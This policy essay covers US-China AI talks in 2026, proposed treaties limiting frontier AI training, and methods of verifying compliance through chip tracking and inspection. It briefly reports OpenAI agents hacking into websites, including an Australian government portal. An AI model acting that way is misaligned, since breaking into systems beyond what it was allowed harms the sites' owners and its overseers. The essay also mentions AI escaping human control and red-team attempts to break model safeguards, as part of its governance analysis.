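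Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call.

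Even a vaguely defined communication channel between the two governments could be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. With a direct line, Chinese officials could ask their American counterparts to explain the intrusion.

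However, the channel would not limit what OpenAI may train, and it would do little for detection because each government would choose what to report. It would help modestly in an assurance game. If both governments promptly reported embarrassing incidents for several years, each would have better reason to believe the other's future promises.

### What they only discussed in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. These were only plans for talks, but an actual exchange of testing methods could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger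 closer together without either having to slow down.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid friction over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips abroad.

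The official Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) relays from Xinhua, attributes the statement on human control to Xi alone. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had said much the same at the White House in September, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). The Chinese account also records an agreement to draw up an action plan, but for the US-China relationship as a whole. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

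A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a more specific understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

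His wording also leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could cover far less. If an AI system chose targets for one small drone, the first phrase would require a human, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It is best treated as an oral understanding that one side has reported. Even if both sides keep it, it restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to train larger models.

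The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" has weaker support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which puts the phrase in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone. Global Times's account, based on Xinhua's report, mentions no such agreement. The claim may have come from a Fox News interview in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together, but that was one leader's statement of intent. CNA reports that Trump also told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

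It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's November exchange separately or treated the Shenzhen meeting as part of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

By late November, then, the two governments had agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but had not agreed to limit development. This outcome fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because mutual racing is stable in both. The leaders' beliefs are better evidence of which game the two countries are playing. According to VOA, Trump called AI "almost completely good" at APEC, with "some bad elements" that need watching. If he means this, he probably puts p well below the level at which restraint would appeal to him.

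### The argument from deadlock

Chatham House judged enforceable agreements politically untenable before the September summit. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through a treaty, because it hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The AI race makes both problems worse, because the winner would gain an advantage that rivals could not match and each country regards losing as a threat to its existence.

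Congress can indeed make OpenAI test its models without China's agreement, but an American statute cannot stop a Chinese developer from creating a danger that reaches the United States. Domestic law would be enough if the US government feared only accidents at American companies. If it also feared accidents at Chinese companies, it would have something to gain from a treaty, and Chatham House's argument would be much weaker.

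Chatham House wrote that competition had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. The United States and China have since agreed to a dialogue, but they have not moved any closer to enforceable rules. Chatham House expects that durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. In the game, a crisis would raise both governments' estimates of p at the same time. It might also destroy trust, particularly if each blamed the other.

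Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accepts that the two countries can talk but doubts that talks will lead to limits. The Straits Times reports that he told AFP an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump has more leeway to approve discussions because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. That confidence could also make Trump less willing to accept limits, since a country that expects to win a race has less to gain from stopping it.

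### Rivals that have shared dangers before

The main reply to the sceptics is that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger without trusting or liking each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms treaties during the Cold War. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues for practical cooperation on AI safety alongside competition.

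The Center for International Security and Strategy identifies dangers that neither the United States nor China can easily turn to its advantage. It warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that small groups or individuals might use AI to misuse biology in ways once possible only for advanced state laboratories. A pathogen released by such a group could spread in both countries, which fits the assumption that a disaster harms both countries wherever it begins.

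American and Chinese forces already have a safety arrangement of this kind, a 1998 agreement that created regular meetings to reduce accidents between them at sea and in the air. They held one in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they reviewed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft.

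The arrangement has survived serious disputes, but with interruptions. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel could be suspended in the same way, when each side most needed an explanation from the other.

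The maritime talks help ships avoid collisions but do not limit how many ships either navy may build, so they are a good precedent for the incident channel but a poor one for limits on training. Some Chinese supporters of cooperation also favor narrower measures. A scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers work on clearly shared risks, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises.

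### Obstacles inside the United States

If Trump did agree to binding limits, he would face a difficult vote in the Senate. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present before it can be ratified, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed, by 51 votes to 48.

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, CNA reports, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. A treaty would still need votes from both parties, because a majority party almost never holds 67 Senate seats. The House does not vote on ratification, but both chambers would have to pass the statute imposing the treaty's duties on American companies.

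Some Democrats want to go much further than Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. But supporting regulation at home does not necessarily mean supporting a deal with Beijing. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship with China once the new Congress meets. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks the election made it harder for Trump to deliver what he has promised.

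A president can avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which needs a simple majority in each chamber, although in practice a bill often needs 60 votes in the Senate because of its procedural rules. A president can also make some agreements on his own authority. The dialogue and the incident channel went ahead without a Senate vote.

Agreements that depend on one president are easier to make but give the other side less assurance. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama had not submitted to the Senate as a treaty. If Chinese leaders doubted that the next president would keep a similar promise on AI, they would have less reason to restrain their own developers in the meantime.

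Divisions within the executive branch cause problems long before any vote. Bessent has publicly complained about delays in chip restrictions at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. Guo told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who best understand how to test frontier models often lack political or regulatory authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Either group would struggle to produce rules through its own dialogue, because the officials could not judge test results and the experts could not commit their governments.

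### China's objections to inspection and to slowing down

Outside inspection would threaten Chinese companies' secrets. An inspector might need to examine a developer's chips, training records and perhaps the model's weights. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Beijing would therefore have to believe that the United States could not use inspections to spy. American companies have similar worries, and Chatham House notes that private developers everywhere have commercial reasons to resist verification. Inspectors may be able to check some limits without seeing the weights, and the more they can learn that way, the weaker this objection is.

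The evidence that China objects to slowing down comes more from commentators than from officials. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who believed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected further American controls, and thought these would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Someone who holds this view will probably see a proposed joint slowdown as another attempt at containment. Xi was friendlier when he told Trump in September that the two countries had "even more reasons to cooperate" on AI than to compete, but he was not offering to slow down.

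China's position would depend heavily on the kind of limit. A cap on training at the size of the largest American model would at first restrain only American developers, while Chinese ones caught up. A freeze on each country's stock of advanced chips would preserve the American advantage. Bessent believes China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, Beijing has good reason to refuse a freeze.

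Washington could offer China chips in return for accepting limits, but its present position leaves little room for that. Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

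## What the proposed treaties would require

Whether governments would sign a treaty on frontier AI depends partly on what it would require of them. Researchers have published several designs. The four below differ in what triggers a duty, what the duty is, who decides and which states take part.

| Design | Trigger | Main duty | Who decides | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute above a level set by safety institutes | Audits during development, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National AI safety institutes | Must include the United States and China |
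| Draft superintelligence agreement | 10^22 FLOP for supervision, 10^24 for a ban | No large training runs, no research that would make up for them | A council of the United States and China | As many states as possible |
| International agency with a secure-chips agreement | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Regulation of frontier developers to a common standard | National regulators, monitored by the agency | States that want advanced chips |
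| Framework convention with protocols | Set separately in each protocol | General duties first, specific ones later | The parties together | Broad, though fewer may join each protocol |

Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, the run would take about seven weeks. The proposed treaties differ greatly in what they would require of the company and who could stop it.

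### A pause when safety institutes object

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to count compute and revise the threshold as technology changed. Ideally the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

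If the institutes chose 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to let the American institute or another public body test the model at approved intervals during training. The testers would see at least some of the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could examine the company's information security, risk management procedures and safety culture. If the institute concluded partway through training that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the US government would have to make the company pause.

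China would probably have no direct say in that decision. The most revealing tests need deep access to a model and staff with security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Other members would have to recognise its results. That protects company secrets, but China would have to trust an American agency's judgment of an American company, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese agency's judgment of a Chinese one.

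The central rule also does not say what happens if tests are inconclusive, as they often would be. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet states must impose a pause only when the institutes determine that it does. Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe. Conversely, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. The institutes might stop most frontier training if doubt were enough for a pause, but very little if they had to prove danger.

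Some rival proposals would move the largest training runs into a single international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves runs above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and prohibits any run above 2.5 × 10^25. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes no exemption for an international laboratory, which would face the same audits as a company.

### A halt to large training runs

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote the strictest of the four designs. They published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They think that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. Their draft sets these limits:

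- a ban on training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further;
- advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- no supervision below 10^22 FLOP.

The company's run is 200 times over the limit, so it could not go ahead. If the company cut its plan to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have to disclose its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An international technical body could pause training later if the model showed worrying abilities. The same body could exempt work it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

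Some existing models already exceed the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The draft would let companies keep running those models. It sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute.

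The draft also controls chips, to stop companies from secretly exceeding its limits on training. Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The technical body would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

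The draft's most unusual provisions restrict research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is slower than Ball's figure. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years and could be trained without supervision. A cap on compute alone would therefore become less effective over time. But under the restrictions, an engineer might break the law by publishing a better way to train a language model, and the draft concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

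An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, home to TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, would need a separate arrangement because of its disputed status.

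The draft would begin with transparency measures and add stricter duties as political support grew. Chip controls could also be phased in, covering clusters of more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a dishonest government time to hide smaller clusters.

### Chips as the reward for regulation

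*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on national regulation rather than a ban. Each state would supervise training runs above 10^26 FLOP on its own territory. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national systems and monitor whether they met common safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced AI chips.

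The company would have to notify the US government before training began and, in time, submit a risk assessment. Belfield expects that regulators might eventually require companies to get their approval before training and again before release. The company would also have to protect the model against theft and share the results of its safety tests. If the American regulator was satisfied, the run could go ahead. The international agency would check the regulator's system, so it would not need to rule on each model.

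The reward for joining is access to chips, which matters far more to some countries than to others. India or Brazil would have a strong reason to set up a certified regulator, because neither could easily get advanced chips any other way. The United States has much less to fear from losing its certificate, since American companies design most of the chips. China might gain a great deal from a certificate, but only if the United States agreed to sell to certified states. China would want that promise in writing, because the proposal builds on existing American export controls, which aim to keep the best chips from China.

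Belfield's proposal also depends on chips remaining scarce and frontier training remaining expensive. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to train frontier models across many small sites. He also expected American regulation to grow out of President Biden's order requiring developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

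### General duties first, protocols later

Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the most workable form for AI may be a framework convention that leaves the details to later protocols, rather than a series of separate treaties on isolated issues.

If the convention at first only required states to cooperate in assessing the risks of advanced AI, the American company could train its model as planned. The parties could later adopt a protocol requiring developers to give sixty days' notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The company would have to give notice if the United States joined the protocol and Congress passed the necessary law. But belonging to the convention would not normally oblige the United States to join the protocol, so a Chinese company might have to give notice while its American rival did not.

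Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They favour a hybrid that has a wide scope but sets firm obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. They also recommend listing the planned protocols in the convention, with deadlines for negotiating them, and setting up an institution to verify and implement the obligations.

A timetable in the treaty would make delays easier to see, but states could still miss the dates. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that agreement on general duties may barely affect frontier training. A second round of negotiations would face the same objectors as the first.

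### Breadth against depth

Each duty added to a treaty gives some states a reason not to join. Suppose 100 states would agree to report serious AI incidents, 40 of them would also let outsiders audit their developers, and only five of those would also let an institute order a pause. A treaty with all three duties would have five members. A treaty with only the reporting duty could have 100, but it would do little more than collect reports.

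The number of members matters less for frontier AI than for most subjects, because a few countries do most of the training. The deeper treaty would cover far more frontier training than the broader one if its five members included the United States and China, but almost none if they were all small European states.

A treaty with few members becomes less effective over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. An American company could also avoid the pause by renting a data centre in a country that had stayed out. A strict agreement between a few powers therefore has to bring in many more countries or keep outsiders from getting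 AI chips.

Under the superintelligence draft, two countries would settle the terms, and almost all others would join to get chips, gain security benefits or avoid sanctions. France, for example, would have to give up frontier training under rules it could not vote on unless it won a seat on the council. According to the draft, major powers will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They would therefore probably demand more say, and each new council member would add another veto. Belfield's design would require less of each state and need less pressure to attract members, but it would permit the training of models that the draft would ban.

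Vague wording is another way to get states to sign. Suppose a treaty requires "appropriate measures to ensure that frontier models are safe". The United States could decide that a company's own tests are appropriate, while China could require a licence for every model. Both could sign without changing anything. If a US company then trained a model after weak tests, China would struggle to prove that the United States had broken the treaty, because the wording sets no definite duty.

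A duty to notify the other parties of any training run above 10^26 FLOP leaves much less to argue about. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, and a state that expects to exceed it has a clear reason not to sign. Drafters can address the first problem by letting someone revise the threshold later. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have proposed a yearly meeting of the parties in Geneva, and other researchers think a threshold may need revision every couple of months. Few parliaments could approve changes that often, so the power would have to go to experts or officials, and a state that joined would be accepting limits it had not yet seen.

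### Whether the details must come first

The existing proposals give some support to the objection that talk of a treaty is premature because nobody can say what it should contain. Among those that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews, the compute level at which regulation begins varies ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10^25 in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. The proposals also disagree about whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe or regulators should have to prove that it is dangerous.

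Supporters of a treaty reply that negotiators settle the details once they share a goal. Countries begin trade talks because they want more trade, without knowing which tariffs will survive. Each side has industries to protect and terms it will refuse, and it learns the other's limits by bargaining. On this view, it is too early to say that China or the United States would never accept a treaty, because either might accept an unwelcome term in return for something else. Treaties can also leave technical rules to annexes that the parties update. The superintelligence draft does this, and treats many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

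Supporters sometimes cite the pandemic agreement as an example of what happens without a shared goal. Governments decided in 2021 that they needed an agreement, but they wanted different things from it, including fairer access to vaccines, more money for poorer countries and stronger supply chains. The text they adopted in May 2025 left health policy to national governments, and the rules for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits to a later annex. More technical detail in 2021 would not have resolved their disagreement about the agreement's purpose.

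The reply makes a convincing case for starting talks but a weaker case that they would succeed, because a shared goal can be too general to produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted international control of atomic energy, but they disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. The United States and China both say they want AI to remain under human control, but they have not agreed that this requires limits on training.

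Some details also affect which developers a treaty would restrict. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might bind only the leading American developers, while a cap of 10^24 would bind their Chinese rivals too. Negotiators therefore could not leave the cap as a technical detail to settle later, though they could more safely postpone the format of a notice or the exact definition of an AI chip.

### How an agreement would end

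Before governments accept limits on frontier AI, they will want to know how long the limits would last. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that proposals have paid little attention to this. Finke compares the exit terms of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The exit terms mostly deal with a party that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

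Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute. They could lift the cap in steps as conditions were met, instead of ending the agreement all at once. A good condition would track the danger and be easy to check. It would also respect national sovereignty, since a government that changed its mind and could not leave the agreement might cheat. The table gives Finke's own ratings of the main options.

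| Condition for lifting limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

None of these conditions is both the best at tracking the danger and the easiest to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but shows nothing about safety. Years without incidents would also be weak evidence, because they would reflect only the models allowed under the cap, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger most closely, but experts disagree on how much would be enough. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output, and to lift the cap only if they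 fail. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one protected system, and none of them broke it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Because nobody can yet write a reliable condition, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose one. The condition would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on it in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

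This makes the default very important. Under Finke's plan the limits lapse unless the parties agree to keep them, so a government that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. The superintelligence draft would instead keep the limits until conditions were met, such as safety researchers having years of success and experts agreeing that their methods worked. The council could relax the limits only by consensus, so the United States or China alone could keep them in place after the danger had passed. Which default a government preferred would depend on whether it feared superintelligence or a permanent ban more.

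Many arms treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party itself usually judges whether they have. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. Even without such a clause, the general law of treaties sometimes allows a party to withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks that a non-member's sudden progress towards more advanced AI could qualify.

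Finke would let members withdraw in response to extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

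Four months' notice gives the remaining parties little time. Suppose the agreement had capped training at 10^24 FLOP, and the American company had been using its 50,000 H100s to run older models. If the United States gave notice on 1 January, the company could prepare its data and code during the notice period and start training on 1 May. It would pass the old limit in about six hours and finish the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP run in mid-June.

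A departing country would also keep whatever its researchers had learned. Finke's agreement caps compute but does not restrict research. If efficiency tripled every year, after five years the same run would match one that takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. A long cap on compute alone could therefore make the jump in capability larger when it ended, which is another reason the superintelligence draft restricts research too.

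That draft includes further measures to reduce the advantage of leaving. The council could limit annual world production of AI chips so that no country built up a stockpile. Every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval, given only after it considered whether the buyer might withdraw. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after it had left. Members would also stop supplying new chips to countries outside the agreement. This would hurt most countries badly but would be a weaker threat against China if it could make enough of its own.

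Destroying the existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would give the surest protection, because a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and the others would have time to respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects that option because everyone would lose the use of today's AI, and accepts that a country could break out more quickly as a result.

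## Detecting and stopping violations

Few governments would hold back their own developers unless they could tell whether their rivals were doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of finding out into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

- developers did the work they declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
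- no large data centre went undeclared.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where the checks were weakest. If three checks each had a 90% chance of exposing a violation but the search for undeclared sites had only a 30% chance, a careful violator would use an undeclared site and face about a 30% chance of exposure. Combining methods can strengthen a weak check. If satellites, whistleblowers and spies each had a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 78%.

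### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to stages of the supply chain that are even more concentrated. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

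Chips already in use are harder to track because millions exist and nobody has kept a central record. Countries would have to declare them, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. If a data centre declared 20,000 chips but 2% were missing, checking 150 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether chips left between visits.

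These inspections need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, servers in known places could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a major intelligence service.

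The table gives that study's estimates for some of the main methods, which assume very strong political support.

| Method | What it would show | Feasibility | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns them and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and counting | Whether declared chips are present | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored entrances and exits | Whether chips come or go | High | Under 2 years |
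| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot join in a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network patterns | Whether chips are doing approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether a declaration is true | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitors beside AI chips | What the chips are doing | Medium | 2–5 years |
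| Chips that can run models but not train them | That no training is taking place | Medium | 1–4 years |

The estimates date from November 2024, but the tools do not get closer to ready just because time passes. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on secure monitors, a tiny amount compared with what companies spend on the chips.

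### What declared data centres are doing

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are doing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100 might deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, less than half its full speed. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips running for 29 days.

The American data centre with 20,000 chips has 600,000 chip-days available every 30 days. If its operator could account for only 560,000 of them, the remaining 40,000 would be more than enough for a banned run. To show through what researchers call compute accounting that no such run took place, the operator would have to account for over 95% of the total.

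Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it, which would take far less compute than repeating the whole run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, run them again on chips that both sides trusted, and compare the results. This might not expose a skilfully faked record, and researchers are still developing tests for fakes. Chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper might use 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. Inspectors need to know how much repetition is normal before they can tell whether any compute is missing.

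A different approach would make large training runs impractical. The operator could arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. A group could still answer users' questions, because little data has to travel in or out. Training across thousands of chips requires them to exchange much more data, so the slow links would delay it. Inspectors could check the equipment without reading any code. However, slow links might also restrict legitimate services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective.

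Baker and colleagues group the verification methods into six layers. Each could in principle complete all four checks by itself:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with repeating parts of the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
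- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Features inside the chips would give the fullest view, but they are hard to secure. Researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and a manufacturer often cannot repair a design flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices could be added to existing chips, but they can only infer what a chip is doing, which leaves a margin of error. Precise results might require millions of these devices.

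The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. They would also support the technical layers, because a government that tampered with chips or sensors would need people to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

### Keeping trade and military secrets

Confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, could let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Both sides would first read and approve a test program. The developer would then supply an encrypted model. The hardware would run only the approved program and release only a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

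This protection works only if the chip is secure. If China tested an American model on American-designed chips, it would have to trust hardware that its rival might have altered. Baker and colleagues instead suggest a small computing cluster with divided control. China could supply and guard the chips while American staff controlled the room and everything that left it. Neither side would need to trust the other completely, but nobody has yet built such a facility to verify a treaty.

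Military work is more sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites. If a model handled secret material outside those sites, inspectors could first watch it process harmless data and record the chips' power use. Later they would check only that the power use followed the same pattern. If the pattern changed, the government might have to reveal more or leave the suspicion unresolved.

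Even with these methods, each side would have to reveal where it kept its chips, and the other could target those places in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute, to show how much is already visible. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But its catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

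Size is the main factor in whether a data centre can be found in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of an ordinary commercial building. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above about 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

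Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 sites, inspectors would have 200 false leads to follow.

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Their figure for what satellites can find rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

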